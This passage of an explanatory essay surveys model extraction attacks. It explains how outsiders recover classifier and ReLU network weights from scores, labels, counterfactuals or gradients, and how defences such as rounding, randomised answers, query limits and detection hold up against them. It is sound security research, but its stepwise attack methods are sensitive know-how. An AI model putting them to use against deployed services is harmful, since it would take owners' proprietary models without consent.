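No method recovers the owner's exact weights, because the owner could change them without changing any answer. Besides rescaling individual neurons as described earlier, the owner could reorder the neurons in a layer or add one that is always off. If the owner returns only labels, outsiders also can't detect a common rescaling of all the class scores, as with linear classifiers, or the same quantity added to each score. These changes don't matter to an outsider who wants functional equivalence.

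Fefferman proved in 1994 that the complete set of a network's outputs determines its layers and weights, apart from such changes. His theorem applies to networks that use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU. It didn't include a practical way to find the weights, as Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) point out in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*.

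### Errors pass from layer to layer

Recovered weights are never exact, and an error in one layer affects the measurement of the next. Suppose a second-layer neuron takes the outputs of A and B, written a and b, and switches where a − b = 1. Two of its kinks are at (2, 1), where a = 2 and b = 1, and (4, 2), where a = 5 and b = 4.

Suppose the outsider estimates A's weight on x₂ as −0.9 instead of −1. The outsider then calculates a as 2.1 and 5.2 at these two kinks, and concludes that the second-layer neuron's weights are in the ratio 1 to −1.033 instead of 1 to −1. Both errors carry over into the outsider's calculations for the third layer.

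Small errors also make it harder to sort the kinks by neuron. The outsider groups kinks by checking whether they fit a single flat surface. With inexact inputs, kinks from the same neuron no longer fit perfectly, so the outsider has to allow some tolerance and may include unrelated kinks.

Precision matters much more in recovering weights than in copying a network by training. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with a single hidden layer. On a network with 784 inputs, 128 neurons and 100,480 weights and constants, their method used about 1.2 million queries and left weight errors of up to 0.29. On the same network, the attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used about 3 million queries and left errors of at most about 0.0000000014 in the weights and 0.00000003 in the output. The computation took less than an hour.

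### Recovery with scores since 2020

The deeper networks in the 2020 experiments were much smaller. The only one with three hidden layers had 1,110 parameters (weights and constants). Canales-Martínez and colleagues later tested a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs and had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 1.2 million parameters. Their experiment determined only the signs, and they assumed that the outsider had already found the sizes of the weights by the 2020 method.

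Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) ran both steps together in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* and found that recovering the sizes took nearly all the time. They recovered a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. More votes didn't always settle a sign, and most of the benefit came from about the first 15 kinks, whereas the original method used 200. Signs were hard to settle for neurons with weights similar to those of others in the same layer, since a nudge that affects one of these neurons also affects the others like it.

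Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating the Deep* that no earlier attack could reliably recover weights beyond the third hidden layer. They identified two causes. Sometimes the outsider had too few varied kinks to determine all of a neuron's weights, and the old method returned wrong ones. At other times, the method mistook a later layer's kinks for those of the layer under attack. The researchers corrected both faults and recovered networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. On 73% of the input space, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.036%. Theirs is also the first complete method to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows as a power of the network's size instead of doubling with each added neuron.

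All these attacks need the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Few services return them.

### Recovery from labels

With labels only, the outsider can't see kinks, because the label is usually the same on both sides of them. The outsider can only see where the label changes, but this is enough. Within any region where no neuron switches, the network is linear, so the decision boundary there is flat. The boundary bends where it crosses a neuron's switching surface, and the outsider can find these bends.

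1. Pick two random inputs with different labels and bisect between them to reach the decision boundary.
2. Find a second boundary point close to the first. The two points give a direction along the boundary.
3. Continue in that direction until the path leaves the boundary. The bend lies there.
4. Measure which way the boundary faces on each side of the bend. To do this, step slightly off the boundary and find how far each feature must move, on its own, to get back to it. The shorter the distance, the more that feature counts.

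The outsider now has two directions, each perpendicular to one of the flat pieces. Crossing the bend switched only one neuron, so once the two directions are scaled to the right lengths, their difference is a multiple of that neuron's weights.

Suppose there are three features and the directions at one bend are (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1). The neuron's weights must be a combination of these two directions, so its weights on x₂ and x₃ are equal, but its weight on x₁ could be anything. At another bend of the same neuron, the directions are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1), so its weights on x₁ and x₃ are equal. Together, the two bends show that the weights are proportional to (1, 1, 1), although their sign remains unknown.

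With three features, any two bends have a common solution, so the outsider needs another check that they belong to the same neuron. With the 784 pixels of a small image, bends from different neurons almost never have a common solution, so finding one is good evidence that the two bends belong to the same neuron.

In 1991, Baum posed the problem of learning networks from labels and gave a proven method for up to four neurons. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, Asiacrypt 2024) presented the first attack that in theory recovers ReLU networks completely from labels. Its running time grows roughly as n·2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k hidden layers. With two hidden layers, four neurons take about 17 million steps and eight take about 10²³. The recovered networks had at most four neurons, though some had 100,000 parameters because each neuron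 had thousands of inputs.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented the method using bends at Eurocrypt 2025. They determine the sign by following the decision boundary in both directions from a bend. The next bend tends to be closer on the side where the neuron is on, because changes there pass to later layers and can switch another neuron. They estimated that this takes about 100 bends per neuron in the first layer and 1,000 in later ones. They reported recovering a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters, for which the earlier attack would have needed 2²⁵⁶ steps.

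This demonstration was weaker than it sounds because, as Ito, Miura and Todo point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the program could read the trained network's internals. It calculated the directions of the boundary exactly and saw which neurons had switched, whereas an outsider would have to estimate both from labels. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues later added a test that used only labels, but on an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They had set its weight vectors at right angles to one another and adjusted its constants so that each neuron was on about half the time, which makes the signs much easier to find.

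### Neurons that never switch

Both kinds of attack need to observe a neuron switching between on and off, so they miss any neuron that stays on or stays off for every input. Missing a neuron that is always off does no harm because it never affects the output, but a neuron that is always on does affect it.

If B is on for every input the outsider tries, the outsider doesn't know that B exists. The earlier second-layer neuron, which switches where a − b = 1, then switches at a = 2 when b = 1 and at a = 5 when b = 4. No weight on a alone can fit both, so the outsider can't recover this neuron correctly either.

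In October 2025, Ito and colleagues argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this problem undermines the claim of polynomial time. They tested networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons, trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. In each layer, they looked for the neuron that switched least often on random inputs. The probability of seeing it switch fell exponentially with depth. A neuron's share of the bends was roughly proportional to this probability. For a neuron that is off for one random input in a million, the outsider would therefore have to collect about half a million bends to find one that belongs to it.

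In one experiment, missing one always-on neuron in the ninth layer made the estimated weights in the tenth layer point in the wrong direction. Collecting more bends reduced the error only up to a point. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an outsider can't choose the width.

Their solution, cross-layer extraction, works because an always-on neuron is a linear function. If B is always on, b always equals x₁ + x₂ − 2, and the condition a − b = 1 becomes a − x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0. The outsider can fit this equation using a and the original features, without knowing B's weights separately. The copy then gives the same answers as long as B stays on.

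The evidence that label-only recovery becomes exponentially hard comes from experiments with searches that start from random inputs. A neuron that never switches between on and off across random inputs might still switch on inputs chosen more cleverly. But a neuron that is on for every possible input never switches, so methods that rely on switching can't recover it with any number of queries.

### Trained networks recovered from labels

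In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported what they believe is the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone. Their attack replaces the walk along the boundary with a calculation on directions the outsider has already measured. A neuron's weights form part of the boundary's direction on the side where the neuron is on, so the two tend to line up more closely there than on the other side. In the example with weights (1, 1, 1), the angle is about 19 degrees to (2, 1, 1) and about 55 degrees to (1, 0, 0), so the neuron is on where the boundary's direction is (2, 1, 1).

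In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using exact measurements and 50 bends per neuron, this calculation gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in the second to fifth layers. Walking along the boundary gave the right sign for 337.

The complete attack also has to reject false matches, because bends from a later layer can fit together as if they came from a single neuron in the layer under attack. The outsider can test a candidate neuron by calculating where else its surface should cross the decision boundary and checking whether the boundary bends there.

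The target networks had 784 inputs, ten output classes, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 random inputs:

| Trained on | Hidden layers | Bends collected | Queries | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Clothing | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
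| Clothing | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

At Google's 2016 minimum price, the queries would cost about $2.7 million for a network with four hidden layers and $53 million for one with six. The outsider uses almost all of these queries to collect bends. Each bend takes about 265,000 queries, partly because the outsider must measure two directions pixel by pixel.

The random inputs were Gaussian, with each pixel's value drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. These inputs look like static, so agreement on them doesn't guarantee agreement on real images. Copies made by training matched the original much less often on noise than on real pictures, but for recovered weights, agreement could be higher on either. The attack leaves out neurons that are on for at most 1% of the random inputs, and some of these might be on for many real images. It left out three of the 96 hidden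 neurons in the six-layer digits network and one in the six-layer clothing network.

Neither four-layer network had any such neurons, yet one of them had the lowest agreement in the table, so numerical error is the likelier explanation there. But with each hidden neuron's weights scaled to length 1, every recovered set was within 0.00001 of the true one. Agreement on images is therefore probably high for the four-layer networks, though this experiment didn't measure it.

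### Networks that need exponentially many queries

These attacks rely on the way ordinary training arranges a network's weights. Someone could deliberately build a network that would take too many queries to recover. Jagielski and colleagues prove that for any k there are networks with two layers of 3k neurons each that take about pᵏ queries to recover, even if an outsider sees the raw scores. Here p is the number of values each feature can take, which is 256 for a pixel in an ordinary image file.

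A network of this kind outputs zero unless k features all have particular secret values. Three ReLU neurons can detect one value by forming a narrow spike that is zero everywhere else. If the features are pixels with 256 possible values each, four pixels have 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations, and ten have about 10²⁴. Nearly every answer is zero, which rules out only one combination.

The theorem concerns functional equivalence, which requires a copy to match the network on every input. High fidelity is easy here, because with four secret pixels a copy that always outputs zero is wrong on about one random input in 4.3 billion. The difference matters mainly to an outsider, such as an auditor, who suspects that the owner has hidden a special response.

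Jagielski and colleagues also show that checking whether a copy is exact can be infeasible, because deciding whether two networks give the same output on every input is NP-hard even when the weights of both are known. This means that no known method is fast in every case. The proof uses pairs of networks that differ only on inputs that solve a subset-sum problem, in which one has to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given target. Finding a difference between the networks is then as hard as solving the problem. The tree-copying procedure of Khouna and colleagues ends with proof that the copy is exact, but someone who has recovered a neural network from its answers usually has to rely on tests.

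### The distance from deployed networks

The networks that Ito and colleagues recovered from labels in 2026 had about 14,000 parameters, while an image classifier from a few years earlier, trained on a billion Instagram photographs, had 193 million. Depth also makes recovery harder. Going from four to six hidden layers multiplied the number of queries by 20 but added only 4% to the number of parameters. Recovery takes far fewer queries when the network returns scores. The 2020 attack, which used scores, took about 30 queries per parameter, and the label-only attack on the six-layer networks took about 7.5 million per parameter.

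Almost all this work also assumes that the outsider knows how many layers and neurons the network has, that every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, and that the owner accepts any numbers as input. A service that takes ordinary image files allows only 256 values per pixel, which is too coarse to locate a bend precisely. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered ReLU the only assumption essential to their attack, and said in 2020 that all leading models used it or something similar. Many language models now use smoother functions without sharp bends.

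Researchers are working on several of these limits. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the sorting of bends by several orders of magnitude and extends label-only recovery to LeNet-5, a small image network whose neurons each take input from one patch of the picture. Two September papers, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), address the case where the outsider doesn't know the network's design. But faster sorting doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the label-only attack uses nearly all of them to collect the bends. For now, an outsider who wants to copy a large commercial network has to train a copy on the network's answers.

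## How do explanations, rounding and noise change what outsiders can learn?

Outsiders need far fewer queries to recover a classifier from exact scores than from labels, so what the owner returns can matter more than which queries the outsider chooses. Some owners return explanations as well as scores, because customers or regulators want reasons for a decision. Others round or withhold their scores, and researchers have proposed giving some wrong answers on purpose.

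### What one counterfactual reveals

Counterfactual explanations, which the attack on random forests relied on, describe the smallest change that would reverse the decision on an application, such as $10,000 more income. They help the applicant but also show where the decision boundary lies.

The two-feature lender from earlier accepts when 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 is at least zero, so it rejects an applicant at (0, 1). Suppose it explains the rejection by giving the closest point it would accept, measured by straight-line distance, which is (0.6, 0.7). The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle, so the weights are proportional to the change from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.7). That change is (0.6, −0.3), which gives weights of (2, −1). At (0.6, 0.7), 2x₁ − x₂ equals 0.5, so the constant is −0.5. The outsider can therefore find the whole boundary from one explained rejection,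 compared with 23 queries from labels alone.

The same argument works with more features, where the circle becomes a sphere. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one closest counterfactual gives the boundary of any linear classifier, as long as the distance measure is differentiable. Roughly, this condition means that the points at a given distance from a fixed point form a shape with no corners.

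Some distance measures have corners, such as the sum of the sizes of the changes in each feature. Suppose the lender minimizes this sum. Changing x₁ has twice the effect of changing x₂, so the smallest change that gets the applicant at (0, 1) accepted is to raise x₁ alone, to (0.75, 1). The outsider learns one boundary point and that x₁ has at least as large a weight as x₂, but not the ratio between the weights. An applicant at (0, 0) would be told (0.25, 0), and the line through the two points is the boundary. For d features, Otto and colleagues show that d + 1 such counterfactuals are enough to find the boundary unless the outsider starts on it. Explanations that change a single feature are probably the easiest for applicants to follow, but each one reveals less.

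A lender might also add a safety margin to its advice, so that an applicant who falls slightly short of it still gets the loan. If the outsider knows the size of the margin, the margin only doubles the number of queries, because each counterfactual then needs one label query as well.

Otto and colleagues point out that rules in fields like banking often favour linear models because people can understand them. A single explanation can expose such a model, provided the owner returns the true closest counterfactual. Vidal and Ferry (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation, and a counterfactual that is only roughly the closest gives only a rough direction.

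### Counterfactuals from other classifiers

If the boundary is curved, an outsider can use a closest counterfactual to find the straight line that touches the boundary at the counterfactual. Suppose an owner accepts everything inside a circle. An outsider who collects counterfactuals from four accepted points, in four evenly spaced directions, can enclose the circle in a square whose area is 27% too large. Eight counterfactuals give an octagon that is 5% too large, and sixteen give a shape that is about 1% too large. Dissanayake and Dutta analysed this kind of approximation in 2024 for classifiers with smooth, outward-curving boundaries.

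Decision trees and forests have no smooth boundary. Khouna and colleagues' exact procedure works on them, but it needs counterfactuals from regions that the outsider chooses. According to *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), deployed services rarely offer such counterfactuals.

An outsider can also train a copy on the explanations, using each query's counterfactual as an extra labelled example, as Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) did in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. According to *SoK*, their copy of a classifier for the Adult income data reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries, although the outsider knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. Their method could beat an older one that had eight times as many labels and knew the full distribution. Copies improved further when the owner returned several different counterfactuals for each decision,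 which also gives applicants a choice of what to change.

However, treating counterfactuals as ordinary examples causes an error. Suppose the lender's single threshold is 0.6 and the highest-rated rejected applicant the outsider has seen is at 0.5. Every rejected applicant gets the same counterfactual, 0.6, which the outsider adds to the training data as an accepted case. Many training methods put the boundary about midway between the nearest examples with different labels, so the copy accepts ratings from about 0.55. If an applicant relied on the copy and raised her rating to 0.56, the lender would still reject her.

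This boundary shift arises because lenders usually explain only rejections. If the lender also told accepted applicants the smallest change that would have led to rejection, the outsider would have examples just below 0.6 as well. Wang and colleagues applied this idea in 2022 in DualCF, a method in which the outsider requests the counterfactual of each counterfactual. For cases where the owner explains only rejections, Dissanayake and Dutta changed the penalty used in training to account for how close counterfactuals lie to the boundary.

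Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes*, give each counterfactual a label of one half. They summarise each class by a set of typical points, called a prototype, which their method pulls partly towards the counterfactuals. The copy assigns a new input to the class with the nearer prototype. The table shows fidelity with 300 and 500 queries:

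| Data | Counterfactuals as accepted cases | Changed penalty | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 87% / 91% | 90% / 94% | 93% / 96% |
| COMPAS | 88% / 92% | 90% / 94% | 94% / 96% |
| Credit card defaults | 85% / 89% | 87% / 91% | 93% / 97% |
| Home equity loans | 87% / 91% | 89% / 93% | 93% / 95% |

The prototypes did best in every row, but the gaps between the last two columns are often no larger than the reported spread of two to four points. The advantage is clear only for credit card defaults. The hidden classifiers were logistic regressions, which an outsider could in principle recover from one exact counterfactual, so the table compares general training methods and doesn't show how much an outsider could learn by assuming a linear boundary.

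The copies' fidelity also depended on the type of counterfactual. On the Adult data with 500 queries, four methods gave copies with 95–97% fidelity. A fifth, which uses a neural network to generate realistic examples, gave 83%. The researchers attribute this to such generators working poorly on tabular data. Bad explanations therefore protect the classifier to some extent, but presumably they also help applicants less.

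### Gradients

A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the score would change with a slight change in each feature, taken separately. For a linear classifier's total, these rates are the weights, which are the same for every input. A single query that returns the total and its gradient therefore reveals the whole model.

An outsider with exact scores could estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time, which takes d + 1 queries for d features. For a 784-pixel image, one query that returns the gradient therefore replaces 785 score queries.

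The same saving applies to neural networks. The small network in the last section had two neurons, with weights (2, −1) and (1, 1), and multiplied their outputs by 3 and 2. If x₂ stays at 0 and x₁ rises, the gradient is (0, 0) at first, then (6, −3) once x₁ passes 0.5, and (8, −1) once it passes 2. The first jump is three times the first neuron's weights, and the second jump, (2, 2), is twice the second neuron's weights. The outsider can find the jumps by bisection, and each one gives all of a neuron's scaled weights at once, but not which side of the jump the neuron is active on.

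In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of gradient queries needed to learn a network with one hidden layer of this kind doesn't depend on the number of features. In their experiments, learning a model took orders of magnitude fewer queries with gradients than with predictions. Later work used gradients to copy networks without any real data. In the data-free attacks described earlier, a generator must learn to make images on which the copy and the hidden network disagree, and the hidden network's gradient shows directly how to change an image to do this. However, owners often process gradients before showing them, and *SoK* cautions that this complicates any simple rule that clearer explanations leak more.

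### Explanations that reveal little

Many services explain a decision by ranking the features that influenced it most. Two popular tools for this are SHAP, which gives each feature a share of the credit for the prediction, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. LIME also divides each numerical feature into ranges and reports the edges of the range that contains the input's value.

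Magara and colleagues tested whether these explanations help an outsider. They took a published attack that creates its next queries by changing the highest-ranked features of each input, and compared it with a version that changes randomly chosen features, on six datasets and five kinds of classifier. On average, using the ranking lowered fidelity by 0.2 points with SHAP and 0.6 with LIME, so it gave no advantage overall.

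The range edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by 15 to 41 points on a dataset about choosing crops. But LIME's default edges come from the background data, not the classifier. They divide that data into quarters, so an outsider with similar data can calculate nearly the same ones. In the 12 cases where the owner's edges had clearly helped, the outsider's own edges worked just as well, and on the crop data one example per class was enough to compute them. The owner's edges were better, by about 5 points, only when the outsider lacked data for most of the classes.

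The researchers then built an attack that uses no explanations. On datasets with numerical features, its fidelity was 6.9 points higher than the published attack's, and 16.3 points higher when the owner withheld the edges. Withholding the edges would therefore deprive honest users of part of the explanation and give the owner little protection. The new attack assumes that the owner returns scores and that the outsider has similar data and knows the kind of classifier. It was slightly worse than the published attack on purely categorical data.

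These attacks are also much less efficient than they could be. On the crop data, the new attack copied a logistic regression with 91.6% fidelity within a budget of 1,000 queries. That model has seven features and 17 classes, so solving equations from the same scores should take about 136 queries.

### Rounded scores

An owner who wants to reveal less can start by rounding. The earlier outsider recovered the two-feature lender's weights, (2, −1), and its constant, −0.5, from three scores. Here is what the same three queries give when the lender rounds them:

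| Scores returned | Weights recovered | Constant | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.378, 0.818, 0.182 (unrounded in the calculation) | (2, −1) | −0.5 | 0% |
| 0.38, 0.82, 0.18 | (2.01, −1.03) | −0.49 | 0.3% |
| 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 | (1.79, −0.98) | −0.41 | 1.2% |

The disagreement rates are for applicants spread evenly over the square where both features lie between 0 and 1. Even with rounding to one decimal place, three queries produce a copy that makes the same decision as the original for nearly 99% of these applicants, because the errors in the weights and the constant partly cancel.

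An outsider can remove most of the remaining error by making more queries. If the lender rounds to one decimal, the displayed score changes from 0.4 to 0.5 exactly where the true score is 0.45. Along the x₁ axis this happens at x₁ = 0.150, and the change from 0.5 to 0.6 happens at 0.350. The log-odds at these two points are −0.201 and 0.201, a rise of 0.401 over a distance of 0.201, which gives a weight of 2. Bisection finds both points in about 20 queries, accurately enough to put the weight within 1% of its true value. With rounding, the outsider therefore needs several queries for each equation instead of one, but can still obtain the equations.

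In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues tested the effect of rounding the scores from logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels. Decision trees were easier to protect, because the attack uses scores to tell leaves apart and rounding gives more leaves the same score. For most of the trees, rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack, but for two of them rounding didn't help until it reached two places.

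Rounding has little effect on honest users. Rounding scores to two decimal places changes each one by at most 0.005 and leaves every decision unchanged. Withholding scores altogether hinders copying more, since outsiders needed about 20 to 100 times as many queries to copy logistic regressions from labels as from scores, depending on the method and the number of classes. But then a doctor can't tell a 51% chance of disease from a 99% chance, and may need to.

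### Wrong answers at random

An owner could also give wrong labels on purpose. Suppose the threshold lender reverses each decision with a probability of 20%, independently each time. This makes simple bisection unreliable, because one wrong answer at 0.5 permanently sends the search into the wrong half. But the outsider can submit 0.5 fifteen times and take the majority answer, which is wrong only 0.4% of the time. Doing this at each of the seven steps in the earlier search takes 105 queries, with about a 3% chance that at least one step goes wrong.

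Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved in 2019 that repeating queries defeats any defence of this kind if, for every input, the probability of a wrong answer is at most some ρ below one half. The number of queries grows by a factor of 8/(1 − 2ρ)², multiplied by a logarithm. Owners can't avoid this by raising ρ to one half, because their answers would then be worthless.

The researchers also tested a more efficient algorithm designed for noisy answers. When 40% of the answers were flipped, it recovered the 64-feature digits classifier with 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65 at Amazon's prices, compared with $0.09 without any defence. The defence would therefore cost the outsider an extra $3.56, while giving honest customers the wrong answer 40% of the time.

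An owner could store each answer and repeat it whenever it sees the same input. But if the owner flips the answers to different inputs independently, an outsider can submit nearby inputs, such as 0.5001 and 0.5002, and take the majority answer.

Differential privacy, a well-known way of adding noise, limits how much any single training record can affect the result. This does not necessarily protect the model's weights. Tramèr and colleagues gave the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. It protects the data perfectly, but an outsider can easily recover the weights. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that owners might apply differential privacy to the weights themselves, but left open how to do it.

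### Noise near the boundary

Random flips cause errors in easy decisions as well as close ones. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the owner instead learn a range of accurate linear classifiers and pick one at random for each query. The classifiers disagree only on inputs near the boundary, so easy decisions stay the same.

For the threshold lender, this would mean drawing a new threshold between 0.55 and 0.65 for each application. Applicants who score outside that range get the usual decision, and only 2.5% of all applicants get a wrong one. But an outsider who bisects ends up near the middle of the range, where the decisions are least reliable. The lender accepts a score of 0.599 in 49% of attempts, so the outsider would need roughly 10,000 attempts at that score to be fairly sure that the acceptance rate is below one half.

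Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the best query-choosing algorithms failed against this defence. The algorithms chose inputs so close to the boundary that the chance of a wrong answer was about one half, and sometimes higher. When it is higher than one half, a majority vote gives the wrong label.

But an outsider can still succeed with random queries. For the threshold lender, the outsider can submit random ratings and count the acceptances. The varying threshold averages 0.6, so 40% of applications succeed, just as they would with a fixed threshold of 0.6, and the outsider can work out the average from that. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a similar method for many features. The outsider submits random inputs, adds up the accepted ones and subtracts the rejected ones. The total points approximately in the direction of the weights, because wrong answers occur mostly on inputs that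 contribute little in that direction.

This method took up to 10,000 queries to reach a geometric error of about 0.1, a tilt of nearly 6 degrees, and about 10 million to reach 0.001. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, these would cost up to $1 and about $1,000, so the defence makes a rough copy slightly more expensive and a precise one much more expensive. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reported no notable loss of accuracy for honest users, which makes the defence much better for the owner than random flips. Chandrasekaran and colleagues considered input-dependent noise the most promising kind of defence, but suspected that owners would have to give up some accuracy to prevent copying.

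*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) develops this idea for systems that make a prediction and then return the best plan based on it, such as a choice of short videos to recommend. A classifier is the special case in which the plan is to pick one class. When the prediction is close to the point where another plan would be better, the system picks at random between the best plan and its close competitors. It stores the choice and repeats it whenever the same set of competitors comes up.

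Storing one random choice for each set of competing labels, rather than for each input, stops outsiders from getting around the randomness by repeating a query or changing it slightly. Suppose the threshold lender applied this rule to ratings between 0.55 and 0.65. The only competing labels would be "accept" and "reject", so the lender would toss a coin once. If it came up "accept", the lender would then accept everyone rated 0.55 or higher. An outsider could locate the 0.55 cutoff precisely but would never discover the original cutoff of 0.6. This hinders a rival who wants the owner's true predictions, but not an applicant, who only needs to know the rule in force.

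Elmachtoub and colleagues also measure what honest users lose. They prove that the average loss, judged by the owner's predictions, is at most proportional to the width of the zone in which the system alters its answers. In experiments on artificial data, three attacks recovered an undefended system almost exactly with 3,000 queries. Against a defended system, the attacks' errors also fell with more queries, but at 3,000 queries they were still larger than without the defence. For the same loss to users, the defence raised the outsider's error more than adding noise to the predictions did. On a real dataset of video recommendations, the outsider's error also grew as the owner accepted a larger loss.

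The outsiders in these experiments treated every answer as correct. Elmachtoub and colleagues leave outsiders who know about the defence to future work. Such outsiders might, for example, allow for a shifted boundary or discard answers close to it, so the tests probably show the defence at its best.

### Query limits and detection

A limit on queries protects some classifiers much better than others. A cap of 1,000 queries per customer would stop an outsider from recovering a deep network's weights from labels, which takes billions of queries. It wouldn't protect a typical logistic regression, even one that returns only labels. *SoK* points out that monitoring for unusually heavy use is a less convincing defence when attacks need fewer queries. An outsider can also spread the queries over several accounts.

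Query limits do more harm to honest users when the owner sells predictions, since the best customers need the most. Lenders are in a better position because each application can affect the applicant's credit record, which discourages repeated attempts. Zhao, Cao and colleagues see this as a reason applicants might want a copy of the classifier, which they could use to judge their chances without applying.

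An owner can also monitor the pattern of a customer's queries. PRADA (Juuti et al., 2019) raises an alarm when their distribution looks abnormal. Bisection would be easy to notice because its inputs close in on a single point. An outsider who submits real photographs and trains a copy on the labels would probably be harder to tell from an ordinary customer.

How much a detector harms honest users depends on its false alarms. If one customer in 1,000 is copying the classifier, and a detector catches every copier but also flags 1% of the others, it would flag about ten innocent customers for each copier. An owner who blocked or misled everyone flagged would mostly be punishing people with unusual data.

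## What can be learned from decisions one did not choose?

Query limits and detectors work against outsiders who submit test inputs, but many outsiders can't submit any. A loan applicant hears how her friends' applications went, a journalist asks readers to send in their credit reports, and a researcher obtains files from a court. They all work with decisions about real people that the classifier's owner made for its own reasons. Learning from even a random sample of decisions is far less efficient than learning from chosen queries, and real records are usually worse.

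### Who ends up in the sample

Suppose the one-feature lender, whose threshold is 0.6, rejected ten of an applicant's friends, all rated between 0.2 and 0.5. She can infer only that the threshold is above 0.5, and decisions on a hundred more friends rated in that range wouldn't narrow it down. If she guesses 0.75, the middle of the remaining range, her copy disagrees with the lender on 15% of applicants.

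Volunteered records cause a different problem, because people with a grievance are more likely to send theirs in. Out of 1,000 applicants, the lender rejects 600 and accepts 400. If one in ten rejected applicants volunteers but only one in fifty accepted ones does, the outsider receives 60 rejections and 8 acceptances. The lender then appears to reject 88% of applicants, when the true rate is 60%.

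The outsider gets a poor estimate of how many people the lender rejects, but a fairly good estimate of its threshold as long as the records contain everything that the rule uses. On average, the highest rating among rejected volunteers is about 0.590 and the lowest among accepted ones is about 0.644, so the midpoint is 0.617.

### What the records leave out

The two-feature lender accepts applicants when 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 is at least zero. Here x₁ is the applicant's rating and x₂ is her debt, each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of the other. Suppose the records show only ratings. The lender rejects everyone rated below 0.25 and accepts everyone rated above 0.75, but in between the decision depends on debt. At a rating of 0.4, it accepts 30% of applicants. The best copy that uses a single threshold on the rating accepts everyone rated 0.5 or higher. This copy disagrees with the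 lender on 12.5% of applicants, however many records the outsider collects.

A missing feature can also make the outsider think the lender uses a feature it doesn't. Suppose instead that everybody under 30 has a debt of 0.7 and everybody older has a debt of 0.3. The lender then accepts younger applicants with a rating of at least 0.6 and older ones with a rating of at least 0.4. An outsider who knows people's ages but not their debts can fit these decisions perfectly with a separate threshold for each age group, and will probably conclude, wrongly, that the lender uses age. The copy predicts every decision correctly, but young applicants who relied on it wouldn't learn that paying off debt would help them. But the lender does accept fewer young people, so an auditor might object to the rule even after learning that age isn't in it.

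### A rule that changes

Suppose the one-feature lender lowers its threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, and the outsider has 50 decisions from before the change and 50 from after it. The lender rejected applicants rated between 0.5 and 0.6 before the change and approved them afterward. Any threshold in that range contradicts about five of the 100 records, which the outsider might mistake for typing errors. If the outsider settles on 0.55, the copy disagrees with the current rule on 5% of applicants. An outsider who knew the date of the change could discard the older records and expect a disagreement rate of about 1%.

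### Several rules that fit

An applicant's friends may be so similar that their cases can't separate the effect of one feature from that of another. Suppose that among her friends, debt always equals one minus the rating, so that someone rated 0.7 has a debt of 0.3. The two-feature lender then accepts exactly those friends rated 0.5 or higher. The rules "accept ratings of at least 0.5" and "accept debts of at most 0.5" both fit every case as well as the lender's real rule does, and they would still do so after hundreds more friends of the same kind.

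These rules give different advice. An applicant with a rating of 0.45 and a debt of 0.55 has to raise her rating to 0.5 and reduce her debt to 0.5, because the lender would still reject her if she made only one of these changes.

### The German credit score

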